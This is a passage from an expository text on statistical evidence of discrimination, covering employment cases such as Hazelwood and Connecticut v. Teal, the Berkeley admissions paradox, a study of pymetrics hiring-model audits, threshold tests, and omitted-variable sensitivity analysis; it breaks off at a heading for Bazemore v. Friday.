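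The Court thought an intermediate figure might well be the most accurate. If so, Hazelwood had a weak case, because the shortfall reaches two standard deviations once the pool is about 6.1 percent Black and three once it is about 7.7 percent. Stevens thought the evidence was already sufficient. A third of Hazelwood's new teachers had been living in the city when the district hired them, so he saw no reason to exclude the city from the pool. One of his law clerks calculated that, even with the 5.7 percent figure, there was only about a 5 percent chance of so large a disparity. That is the probability of 15 or fewer Black hires. Including equally large surpluses raises it to about 8 percent, by the normal approximation.

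The result also depends on the hiring period. In the 1973–74 school year, 22 of Hazelwood's 1,231 teachers were Black, more than five standard deviations below the about 70 expected even from a 5.7 percent pool. But many of the staff were hired before March 24, 1972, when Title VII began to apply to the district. With the same pool, the evidence looks overwhelming for the whole staff but inconclusive for the new hires.

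### Simpson's paradox at Berkeley

For the fall of 1973, graduate programs at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44 percent of 8,442 male applicants and 35 percent of 4,321 female applicants. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell calculated in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* that this was 277 fewer women than equal rates would have produced, far more than chance could explain. But departments made the decisions, and of the 85 where a comparison was possible, only four had a statistically significant gap against women, while six had one against men.

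This is because women tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into. The figures for the six largest departments come from *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998), a textbook excerpt with the same title as the original article.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
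| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women did better than men in four of the six departments and only slightly worse in the other two, yet their overall rate was 15 percentage points lower. More than half the men applied to A or B, where most applicants got in, but only 7 percent of the women did. A pattern that appears within groups and then disappears or reverses when the groups are combined is known as Simpson's paradox. If K is the department, the overall admission rate for sex g is

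P(D = 1 | G = g) = Σ P(D = 1 | G = g, K = k) · P(K = k | G = g),

where the sum runs over the departments. The first term is the department's admission rate for that sex, and the second is the share of that sex's applicants who chose the department. A difference in the second term can produce an overall gap even if every department admits men and women at identical rates.

One remedy is to apply the same mix of departments to both sexes. Freedman and colleagues weight each department's admission rate by its total number of applicants and get 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women across six departments. Almost all of that difference comes from Department A. Without it, both rates are about 33 percent, so the difference is better evidence of one unusual department than of a general preference for women.

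Bickel and colleagues estimated how many women the whole campus would admit by multiplying each department's overall admission rate by its number of female applicants and adding up the results. Women received 60 more offers than this estimate, a surplus with a probability of 0.0016 if the departments had treated the sexes alike. The calculation assumes that men and women applying to the same department were equally qualified. It also doesn't explain why the departments that women favored had fewer places per applicant. That disparity might be a fair complaint against the university, even if no admissions committee did anything wrong.

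Examining departments one at a time also creates a multiple-testing problem. In 85 tests at the 5 percent level, chance alone produces about four significant results on average. The department with the strongest gap against women had a p-value of 0.00069, which would be strong evidence in a single test. With 85 fair departments, however, the chance that at least one would have a gap that extreme is 1 − (1 − 0.00069)^85, or about 0.057.

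### A balanced result after an unequal stage

Stages of selection can offset one another, much as departments can. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for permanent supervisor jobs to pass a written exam. Four Black employees who had held the job provisionally for almost two years failed it and sued. About a month before trial, the agency made its promotions, using what the appeals court described as an affirmative action program. The table combines the exam counts that lawyers gave the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument with the promotion figures in FindLaw's text of the decision.

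| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, of those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, of all candidates | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

Connecticut argued that this "bottom line," which favored Black candidates, was a complete defense. The Court rejected this defense by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan reasoned that Title VII protects "any individual" from practices that limit employment opportunities. The four employees never reached the second stage, and the promotion of other Black candidates did not remedy their exclusion. The state therefore had to show that the exam measured skills the job required.

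Justice Lewis Powell replied in dissent that the plaintiffs had used group figures from one stage to prove their case and now wanted to stop the employer from answering with group figures for the whole process. Disparate impact is always a claim about groups, as Powell said, but the final figures can't show whether the exam kept out people who could do the job. A generous second stage would produce the same totals whether or not the exam measured ability to do the job. The 1991 amendments fit Brennan's approach, since they require plaintiffs to challenge particular practices wherever the elements of a process can be separated.

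### The pymetrics study

Screening by software before a recruiter sees the applicants is also an early stage. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of such software in use. It uses records from pymetrics, a company whose applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers were likely to reject the rest without further review.

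The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, 0.90 for Black applicants, was above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported similar pooled results.

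Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, because the federal guidelines apply job by job. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant in a z-test. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 136 (17.6 percent) met both conditions, and 82 (10.6 percent) still did after a correction for multiple testing. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions (5.3 percent) met both conditions after the correction.

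The correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, makes the significance threshold stricter. An analyst ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than (k/m) × 0.05, and counts all results up to that rank as significant. With 772 tests, the smallest p-value is compared with about 0.00006 and the hundredth smallest with about 0.0065. The procedure is meant to keep the expected share of false alarms among the significant results below 5 percent. This is less strict than trying to avoid even one false alarm, which would make many real gaps undetectable. The researchers point out that the uncorrected count may matter just as much in practice, since an enforcement agency can choose which employers to investigate.

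Pooling made the gap look smaller here, whereas at Berkeley it had reversed the gap. The positions with large gaps were mixed with many that had small ones or none. Large gaps in opposite directions were not canceling out, since only four positions had an adverse impact on white applicants after correction. But the affected positions received nearly 40,000 applications from Black applicants, 25.9 percent of all the applications Black applicants submitted. If the models had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, about 11,500 more of those applications would have received a recommendation.

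The calculation probably overstates some of these gaps, because it compares Black applicants with whichever racial group did best at each position. The highest of several rates is partly due to chance, especially when a group has few applicants, and the correction for multiple testing doesn't address that.

The missing race data are a bigger limitation. About 60 percent of applicants did not report a race, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics was allowed to ask. The study excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported one. The researchers expect that this led them to undercount adverse impact. That is plausible for the number of positions with adverse impact, since more than half of all positions could not be tested for Black applicants. The percentage of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low if the untested positions differ from the tested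 ones.

The study also did not test validity. It had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models picked people suited to the jobs, and the researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. So the findings suggest only that employers using the models for 82 positions may need to justify using them.

The researchers also looked at each applicant's outcomes across employers. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent (only about 20 people) received no recommendation. For every number of applications, however, total rejection was more common than it would be if decisions were independent. Shared software is one possible reason, since pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days. Another is that some applicants were weaker candidates for every job, which the study could not check. For comparison, the researchers used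 an experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large firms, where the rate of total rejection was close to what independence predicts. But the résumés in that experiment were meant to be equally appealing, so there was little difference in quality to make rejections cluster.

### Pooled data in New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. For a tool that selects candidates or sorts them into groups, the auditor must at least calculate the selection rate for each sex, each racial category, and each combination of the two, then divide each rate by the highest. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample.

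The city's rule (American Legal Publishing) includes an example in which a vendor gives an auditor data from multiple employers. The vendor's tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, for an impact ratio of 0.979. The figures are not broken down by employer or job. According to *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023), an employer can rely on other employers' data if it has never used the tool or if it also gives the auditor its own data, even when they are too few to be statistically significant.

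Allowing this is sensible for a first-time user, who has no records, and for a small employer, which might wait years for enough applicants to test anything. But an auditor who followed the city's example with the pymetrics data would report a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants, and readers of the audit could not learn about the 82 positions. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately. The rule sets only a minimum, so an auditor could report both the pooled ratio and the range across positions with enough applicants. Both would still omit applicants of unknown race, because the required calculations leave them out, as CIO Dive notes.

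## What selection by ability alone would produce

The four-fifths rule, the z-test and Fisher's exact test all measure departures from equal selection rates. They don't test the separate null hypothesis that an employer held everyone to the same standard. If the employer selects members of group g whose ability is at least t_g, that hypothesis is t₁ = t₂. Equal selection rates and equal thresholds can each occur without the other.

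### When the two hypotheses coincide

With a single cutoff t, group g's selection rate is P(A ≥ t | G = g). If ability has the same distribution among both groups' applicants, their selection rates are equal at any cutoff.

Conversely, if a single cutoff gives the two groups equal selection rates wherever the employer sets it, their ability distributions are identical. For any ability level a and higher level b, the share of a group's applicants with ability from a up to b is the group's selection rate at a minus its rate at b. Both rates are the same in the two groups, so the groups have equal shares of applicants in every such interval.

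Equal selection rates at one cutoff prove much less than equal rates at every cutoff, because they require only that the same share of each group lies above that point. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019), a machine-learning paper, draws this distinction for scores. A program's selection rates may be equal at one cutoff and unequal at another, but if its score is statistically independent of group membership, the rates are equal at every cutoff.

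In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian call the assumption that groups have similar abilities "we're all equal." They contrast it with "what you see is what you get," the assumption that the available measurements reflect people's real abilities. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) explains that people have to assume one or the other because the quantity that matters usually can't be measured directly.

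### A model with normal distributions

Suppose ability is normally distributed in each of two groups, and everyone faces the same cutoff. Group 1 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In one version, group 2 has a mean of −0.5 and the same standard deviation. In another, it has the same mean as group 1 but a standard deviation of 0.9. These numbers are hypothetical.

| Group 1 selected | Cutoff | Group 2 selected, lower mean | Group 2 rate ÷ group 1 rate | Group 2 selected, smaller spread | Group 2 rate ÷ group 1 rate |
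|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.28 | 78% | 0.87 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 50% | 0 | 31% | 0.62 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.7% | 0.37 | 7.7% | 0.77 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.24% | 0.24 | 0.49% | 0.49 |

The lower-mean figures use the cutoff's distance from group 2's own mean. A cutoff of 1.28 is 1.78 standard deviations above a mean of −0.5, and 3.7 percent of a normal distribution lies above that point.

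The difference in ability is the same in every row, but the impact ratio falls from 0.62 to 0.24 as the employer goes from selecting half of group 1 to selecting 1 percent. This is because group 2 becomes scarcer, relative to group 1, at higher levels of ability. With equal spreads, the height of group 2's curve divided by the height of group 1's at ability a is

exp(−a/2 − 1/8).

If the groups are equally large, there are 88 members of group 2 for every 100 of group 1 at group 1's average ability, but only 28 for every 100 at the 1 percent cutoff. When this ratio only rises or only falls with ability, the distributions have a monotone likelihood ratio. The same group then has a selection rate at least as high as the other's at every shared cutoff. Gaebler and Goel (2024) use this result in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*.

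By contrast, the gap in percentage points shrinks from 19 at the 50 percent cutoff to less than one at the 1 percent cutoff.

*Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off* (Sackett, De Corte and Lievens, 2009) tabulates the ratio of the groups' selection rates for mean differences of up to 1.5 standard deviations. For a difference of half a standard deviation, with 1 percent of group 1 selected, it lists 0.20 instead of 0.24, apparently because the ratio was calculated from rounded rates. Under the same model, a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations is enough to break the four-fifths rule when the employer selects half of group 1. That threshold falls to about 0.12 when the employer selects 10 percent and about 0.08 when it selects 1 percent.

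Those are long-run averages, and chance affects any single round of hiring. For an employer that selects 30 of 300 applicants, 60 of whom belong to a minority group, Sackett and colleagues put the probability of an impact ratio below 0.8 at 88.5 percent if the groups' means differ by half a standard deviation, and at 24.2 percent if the means are equal. Murphy and Jacobs, in *Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact*, recommend giving more weight to measures such as the standardized mean difference, which, unlike the impact ratio, does not depend on the cutoff.

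The last two columns of the table show that selection rates depend on the spread of ability as well as the average. The group with the smaller spread has more people near the middle and fewer at both extremes, so an easy cutoff slightly favors it and a hard cutoff works against it. At the 50 percent cutoff the rates are equal. A 10 percent difference in spread is enough to violate the four-fifths rule once the employer selects only a tenth of group 1. In Gaebler and Goel's lending example, a bank approves every applicant with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. It approves 50 percent of one group and 38 percent of the other because the chances of repaying are more spread out in one group.

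### Equal rates with unequal cutoffs

In the version where group 2 has the lower mean, an employer choosing by ability has to use a cutoff of 1.28 for group 1 and 0.78 for group 2 to select 10 percent of each group. About 12 percent of group 1's applicants fall between the two cutoffs. The employer rejects them, although it would have selected them if they had belonged to group 2.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) proves a general version of this for judges who decide which defendants to detain before trial. If judges must detain the same proportion of every group, their best option is to detain the riskiest members of each, which generally requires a different risk threshold for each group. American employers can't openly adopt the equivalent policy, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits different cutoffs on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or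 national origin, according to *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a university course outline.

Equal selection rates therefore do not prove neutral treatment. If group 2's applicants were half a standard deviation abler on average than group 1's, equal rates would mean that the employer was requiring half a standard deviation more ability from group 2. Only information about ability can distinguish this case from neutral treatment.

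### Who applies

Selection rates depend on the distribution of ability among applicants, which can differ between groups even when the populations they come from do not. Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and 200 people in each group could do a certain job well. In group 1, 100 of those people apply, along with 300 who could not do it well. Members of group 2 expect to be unwelcome, so those who doubt their ability are less likely to apply, and the group's applicants are 100 people who could do the job well and 100 who could not. An employer that hires exactly the applicants who could do the job well selects 25 percent of group 1's applicants and 50 percent of group 2's.

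Self-selection can also hide a difference in ability between groups. Suppose 400 people in group 1 could do the job well and only 200 in group 2, but many of the ablest members of group 1 have better offers elsewhere. If 100 able and 300 less able people apply from group 1, and 50 able and 150 less able people apply from group 2, an employer that accepts only the able ones selects 25 percent of the applicants from each group. Evidence about whether two populations are equally able therefore can't show how a single cutoff would affect a particular set of applicants.

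People don't always choose to enter the pool. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out that the defendants a judge sees are people the police decided to arrest. If the police target a minority, a comparison that starts with the defendants won't detect the targeting.

Courts have used a version of the equal-rates hypothesis. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a case about intentional discrimination by a trucking company, the U.S. Supreme Court said that, absent some explanation, nondiscriminatory hiring should in time produce a workforce "more or less representative" of the surrounding community. The Court added that an employer could rebut this inference with evidence that the general population did not reflect the pool of qualified applicants.

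We can judge such an answer by using the normal model to calculate how much the groups would have to differ in ability. Of the company's 2,919 white drivers, 62 percent had long-distance jobs, which paid more than city driving, compared with 7 percent of its 180 Black and Spanish-surnamed drivers. With ability equally spread within each group, a single cutoff would produce those rates only if the groups' means differed by about 1.8 standard deviations, among people who already drove for the same company. Some drivers may not have wanted long-distance work, but it is hard to believe that ability explains much of the gap. The Court also had testimony that a manager told a Black driver who asked about long-distance work, "I don't feel that the company is ready for this right now."

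### Discrimination as unequal cutoffs

Gaebler and Goel follow the economist Gary Becker in defining discrimination as the use of different cutoffs for different groups. An employer discriminates against group 2 if t₂ is higher than t₁. Nobody can observe ability directly, so Gaebler and Goel apply the definition to the selector's estimate of each person's chance of success, such as a borrower's chance of repaying. Working out the cutoffs from how the selected people later perform is a separate problem.

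The definition doesn't require hostility. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) notes that Becker's concept included an employer who passes over a group "because he is ignorant of their true efficiency."

In practice, a single cutoff also gives an employer with a fixed number of jobs the greatest total ability. Suppose the employer instead uses cutoffs of 1.28 for group 1 and 0.78 for group 2. It will reject someone from group 1 with an ability of 1.2 and hire someone from group 2 with an ability of 0.8. Swapping the two raises total ability without changing the number hired, and the employer can keep making such swaps until a single cutoff separates those hired from those rejected. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that treating people with similar risks similarly often serves public policy as well as private profit. A lower standard also doesn't always help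 the people it admits. Mitchell and colleagues observe that a loan may damage the credit score of someone who can't repay it.

Selection by ability alone requires a cutoff that is the same for everyone and is based on ability. Duke Power's diploma requirement in *Griggs* applied to everyone, but it excluded Black workers who could do the jobs. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's neighborhood and ignores income and credit history. If minority and non-minority applicants default at the same rate within each neighborhood, the estimates are right on average for each group, and the bank can apply one cutoff to everybody. But it still turns away creditworthy minority applicants who live in neighborhoods with high default rates. Comparing the cutoffs applied to each group would not reveal the problem in either case.

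The definition also does not cover unequal opportunity before the selection. If schools or earlier employers gave one group worse training, its members may be less able to do the job when they apply. An employer that selects by ability alone will then hire fewer of them, and by this definition it has not discriminated.

### Direct and systemic discrimination

In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) provide a way to account for earlier discrimination. In their terms, *direct discrimination* occurs when a selector treats people differently because of their group, even though everything else the selector sees is the same. *Total discrimination* is any difference in treatment between equally qualified members of different groups. *Systemic discrimination* is the part of total discrimination that would remain if the selector applied the same rule to both groups. It comes from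 discrimination in other decisions, which has changed people's abilities or the information about them.

Suppose workers in two groups are equally able, but past supervisors favored group 1 in their references.

| Reference | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30% | 20% |
| Medium | 40% | 30% |
| Weak | 30% | 50% |

A manager hires members of group 1 who have a medium or strong reference, but requires a strong one from members of group 2. The manager hires 70 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 2, so total discrimination is 50 percentage points. Under group 1's rule, the manager would have hired 50 percent of group 2. Direct discrimination therefore accounts for 30 points, and the remaining 20 are systemic. The split depends on which rule is the standard. If the manager had required strong references from everyone, the rates would have been 30 and 20 percent, and the systemic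 part would be 10 points.

The result also depends on the definition of "equally qualified", which Bohren and colleagues say researchers have to choose. If it means having the same references, there is no systemic discrimination to find. If it means having the same ability now, selection by ability alone involves no discrimination. Bohren and colleagues think this definition matches the legal idea of disparate impact, since it allows for differences justified by business necessity. If researchers treat everybody as equally qualified, the whole gap in selection rates counts as discrimination, which brings back the equal-rates hypothesis. Researchers can also use ability at an earlier point, such as when workers entered the labor market, to include the effects of jobs and training that employers later denied them.

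In one experiment, Bohren and colleagues asked hiring managers to rate résumés for entry-level jobs. Some had distinctively white names and others distinctively Black names. The researchers varied work experience to match the different rates at which white and Black applicants had advanced in an earlier hiring study. The managers knew about that study and how it had shaped the résumés. When résumés had the experience each group could expect given those rates, those with Black names were rated about 0.2 standard deviations lower than those with white names. Almost all of this difference came from experience. When experience was the same, the effect of the name was small and not statistically significant.

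This doesn't prove that the managers misjudged anyone, because people may learn useful skills in an entry-level job. But an audit that compared only résumés with the same experience would have found almost no discrimination. The published version, *Systemic Discrimination* (2025), reports a field experiment in which racial disparities accumulated over several rounds of hiring. Employers discriminated more against inexperienced applicants, which kept them from getting the experience that later employers rewarded.

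### What the benchmark assumes about ability

The model treats ability as one number, but most jobs need several abilities, and someone has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose a job needs two uncorrelated abilities, and the groups differ by one standard deviation on the first and not at all on the second. If both count equally, the groups differ by about 0.71 standard deviations on the combined score, because the sum of two uncorrelated measures, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of √2. Sackett and colleagues work through the same arithmetic for tests. At a cutoff that admits 10 percent of the higher-scoring group, the impact ratio is 0.11 if only the first ability counts, 0.23 if both count equally and 1 if only the second counts. An employer that selects purely on ability can therefore get very different impact ratios depending on how it weights each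 ability.

Ability isn't always fixed before the selection. Friedler and colleagues ask when in a person's life a college should measure it, and whether intelligence is set at birth or can change. Expecting discrimination can also affect performance. In another experiment by Bohren and colleagues, two companies paid participants according to a noisy measure of their effort, and one of the companies paid a randomly chosen group less for the same effort. Although the groups started out the same, members of the underpaid group put in less effort because they expected unfair pay, so they also earned less from the company that treated everyone alike.

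Ability may not be the only legitimate reason to select someone. Title VII, for example, lets employers honor genuine seniority systems as long as they don't intend to discriminate. The practical argument for a single cutoff also relies on adding up people's abilities one at a time. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this leaves out how a decision about one person can affect others (refusing a loan to one relative can make it harder for another to repay) and how the same refusal can harm some people more than others. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who generally favor a single cutoff, accept that different standards might be justified if a diverse student body benefits every student, or if lending more to one group would improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

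Mitchell and colleagues also give a broader argument for equal hiring rates, which is that a difference in measured outcomes between groups can be accurate and still be the product of an unjust society. Selecting by ability alone doesn't address this injustice, because it takes the applicants as they are. But equal hiring rates don't give anyone the training they missed, and when abilities differ between groups, equal rates require the employer to treat equally able applicants differently. Ability-only selection is a reasonable benchmark for judging what one employer did with the people who applied, but a poor one for judging whether those people had a fair chance to become able.

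## Omitted variables

An analyst testing whether a bank held everyone to the same standard would ideally compare applicants of equal ability. The records don't include ability, so most studies compare applicants who have similar records. If the records omit something the bank considered, this comparison can suggest discrimination where there was none, or miss discrimination that took place.

### The adjusted benchmark test

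A benchmark test compares groups' selection rates. The adjusted version uses regression to compare people with the same measured qualifications. Gaebler and Goel's example compares approval rates for white and Black loan applicants after adjusting for credit score, income and savings. According to Jung and colleagues, researchers have published hundreds of such studies, on subjects including schools, jobs, policing and medicine.

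In the simplest version, D is 1 if the bank approves the loan and 0 if it doesn't, G is 1 for members of group 2 and 0 for members of group 1, and W is a qualification that appears in the records. The regression is

D = a + bG + cW + error,

and the analyst chooses a, b and c to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. With more qualifications, each gets its own coefficient. The group coefficient, b, is the unexplained gap. If b is −0.05, the bank approved members of group 2 about 5 percentage points less often than members of group 1 with the same recorded qualifications.

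The common reading of b as the amount of discrimination is correct only if the records contain every legitimate factor that influenced the bank and differs between the groups. Jung and colleagues think records rarely meet this condition, because measuring everything relevant to a decision is usually too expensive and most unmeasured factors are at least weakly correlated with group membership.

### The omitted-variable formula

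Suppose the bank also considered a factor Z that the analyst doesn't have. The regression the analyst would like to run is

D = a + τG + βW + γZ + e,

where τ is the gap between people who are alike on both W and Z, and γ is the difference that one unit of Z makes to the chance of approval. A second regression describes how Z itself varies:

Z = k + δG + ψW + u.

Here δ is the average difference in Z between the two groups among people with the same W. Putting the second equation into the first gives

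D = (a + γk) + (τ + γδ)G + (β + γψ)W + (γu + e).

Least squares makes the leftover terms, u and e, uncorrelated with G and W. This last equation is therefore what the analyst gets by running the regression without Z, and its group coefficient is

estimated gap = τ + γδ.

The error from omitting a factor equals the factor's effect on the decision multiplied by its difference between the groups, given the controls. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, suggest remembering this as "impact times its imbalance." *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) notes that statisticians call the result Cochran's formula, after a 1938 paper. If either term is zero, omitting the factor causes no error. For example, a bank may weigh payment history heavily, but if histories are equally good in both groups, omitting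 them doesn't affect the estimated gap.

### Two banks with the same missing variable

Jung and colleagues use payment history as an example of a factor that loan officers see and researchers don't. The table gives hypothetical figures for two banks. All the applicants have the same income, which is the only qualification on record, so the unexplained gap is the difference in overall approval rates.

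| | Bank A, group 1 | Bank A, group 2 | Bank B, group 1 | Bank B, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a clean payment history | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Approved, with a clean history | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Approved, with late payments | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Approved overall | 70% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Bank A treats applicants with the same payment history identically, so τ is 0. A clean history raises the chance of approval by 40 percentage points, and clean histories are 25 points less common in group 2. The formula gives 0 + 0.40 × (−0.25) = −0.10, so an analyst who omits payment history finds a 10-point gap in approval rates even though the bank ignored group membership.

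Bank B's approval rate for members of group 2 is ten percentage points lower than for members of group 1 with the same history. But its applicants from group 2 have better histories, so the formula gives −0.10 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0, and the analyst finds no disparity.

An analyst who has no data on a variable but knows which group ranks higher on it can sometimes tell whether the measured gap is too large or too small. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for US judges, describes an expert who finds that men earn more than women with the same experience but has no data on skill. If women in the job are known to be more skilled on average, the measured gap is probably an underestimate.

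An omitted variable biases the estimate only to the extent that the groups still differ on it after the controls. If the regression controls for credit score, and the share of applicants with clean histories differs by only 5 points between members of the two groups with the same score, the error at Bank A falls from 10 points to 2. Good controls can therefore protect against omissions that look serious. But adding a control can also increase the error. If two omitted factors bias the estimate by 6 points each in opposite directions, the errors cancel, and controlling for only one of them may leave the estimate 6 points off. Some variables don't belong in the regression because they are not legitimate grounds for the decision. Controlling for a badly measured qualification removes only part of the error.

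Logistic regression, which many analysts prefer for yes-or-no decisions, measures gaps as odds ratios, which can change when a variable is omitted even if that variable is balanced across groups. Suppose half of each group has a clean payment history. Among applicants with clean histories, a bank approves 90 percent of group 1 and 80 percent of group 2. Among the rest, it approves 30 and 16 percent. The odds ratio is 2.25 in both cases. If payment history is omitted, the overall approval rates are 60 and 48 percent, and the odds ratio is about 1.6. The linear formula is therefore only a guide to what happens in a logistic model.

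### How strong the missing factor must be

Analysts cannot calculate γδ for an unmeasured factor, but they can use a sensitivity analysis to find what values of γ and δ would overturn the result.

At Bank A, the analyst sees only the 10-point gap. She imagines a missing factor, such as a clean payment history, chooses a value for its effect on approval, and calculates how much less common it would have to be in group 2 to account for the whole gap. A factor that raises approval by 20 points would have to be 50 points less common in group 2. One that raises it by 40 points would have to be 25 points less common, and one that raises it by 80 points, 12.5 points less common. The analyst then decides whether any of these combinations is believable, perhaps by using a survey of payment histories or asking loan officers how they decide.

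This works well for a single factor with natural units. It is harder to apply to something like "character," which has no obvious scale, or to several factors together. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore measure a factor's strength by the share of the variation in decisions that it would explain after accounting for group and the controls, and the share of the variation in group membership that it would explain after accounting for the controls. Their *robustness value* is the share that a factor would have to explain of both to reduce the estimated gap to zero, if the two shares were equal.

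Calculating it takes only two numbers from ordinary regression output, the t-value of the group coefficient (the coefficient divided by its standard error) and the degrees of freedom (the number of observations minus the number of coefficients). With f equal to the absolute t-value divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom,

robustness value = ½ [ √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² ].

If Bank A has 1,000 applicants from each group, the absolute value of t is about 4.7, f is 0.105 and the robustness value is 10 percent. To account for the whole gap, a missing factor would therefore have to explain at least 10 percent of either the remaining variation in decisions or the variation in group membership. In the example, payment history explains about 16 percent of the first and 7 percent of the second, which together are exactly enough. A factor that explained 6 percent of each would make the gap statistically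 insignificant without erasing it.

Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend reporting a worst case. If the missing factor explained all the remaining variation in Bank A's decisions, it would need to explain only 1.1 percent of the variation in group membership to eliminate the gap.

A larger sample doesn't make a gap more robust in this sense. Bank A's robustness value would still be 10 percent with a million applicants, although t would be enormous. In the earlier example, where a program advances 30 percent of 100,000 men and 29.5 percent of 100,000 women, the robustness value is only about half of 1 percent, so almost any overlooked difference between the applicants could explain the gap.

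Whether 10 percent is reassuring depends on the setting. One way to judge is to compare the missing factor with measured ones. Cinelli and Hazlett studied whether people injured in attacks on villages in Darfur, Sudan, had different attitudes toward peace, and found a robustness value of 13.9 percent. They argued that sex was probably the main characteristic that attackers within a village could use to choose victims. A missing factor as strong as sex would explain 1 percent of the variation in who was injured and 12 percent of the variation in attitudes, too little to erase the result. The comparison needs a formal calculation because omitting a factor can distort the apparent strength of the measured ones.

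### An unmeasured factor in police frisks

Jung and colleagues studied frisks, the pat-downs that New York police officers gave some of the pedestrians they stopped between 2008 and 2011. They estimated that Black and Hispanic pedestrians had about twice the odds of being frisked as white pedestrians with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon. But officers also see things they don't record on the form, such as how someone answers a question, and may have good reason to act on them. To examine how such omissions could affect their estimate, Jung and colleagues adapted a method that Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin published in 1983 for a missing factor that is either present or absent.

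The method requires assumptions about how common the unseen factor is, how much it raises the odds of a frisk, and how much it raises the odds that a frisk would find a weapon. The data then determine the rest. For example, officers might frisk half of a group of people who have identical records, and find a weapon in 2 percent of those frisks. An analyst could then assume that 40 percent of the group gave suspicious answers, and that such answers triple both odds.

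1. Only one pair of frisk rates fits these assumptions and averages 50 percent. Officers must have frisked about 39 percent of the people who answered normally and 66 percent of the others.
2. It follows that about 53 percent of those frisked gave suspicious answers, compared with 27 percent of those not frisked.
3. Only one pair of weapon rates then fits the 2 percent found. About 1 percent of the people who answered normally had a weapon, and 2.9 percent of the others.
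4. The people whom officers did not frisk therefore had a 1.5 percent chance of carrying a weapon, on average, and not the 2 percent that the records alone suggest.

The analyst re-estimates the racial disparity with the corrected risks, repeats the process for many combinations of assumptions, and reports the smallest and largest results. Jung and colleagues let the factor have any prevalence in each racial group and multiply each set of odds by up to three. Even at the low end of the range, officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians who were equally likely to be armed.

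The researchers based the limit of three on a test with artificial data, for which they knew the true disparity. They hid 20 variables that describe the circumstances of a stop, including "fits description," and found that allowing for a hidden factor of that strength more than covered the resulting error. Hiding the variables changed the estimates surprisingly little, because a missing factor causes a large error only if it is fairly common and related to all three of race, risk and frisk decisions, and few of the 20 were. The test is good evidence about omitted variables that resemble those on the form, but weaker evidence about an officer's impressions, which could matter more than anything the form records. The analysis also assumes that the hidden factor has the same effect for every group, though the researchers report that relaxing this assumption made little difference in preliminary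 trials.

No calculation can settle whether an important factor has been omitted. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that the data alone cannot refute even the assumption that omitted-variable bias is zero, and that different definitions of a missing factor's importance lead to different robustness checks. Researchers often skip these checks. Cinelli and Hazlett found 64 papers published in three leading political science journals in 2017 that clearly relied on a causal method other than a randomized experiment, and only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

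### *Bazemore v. Friday*

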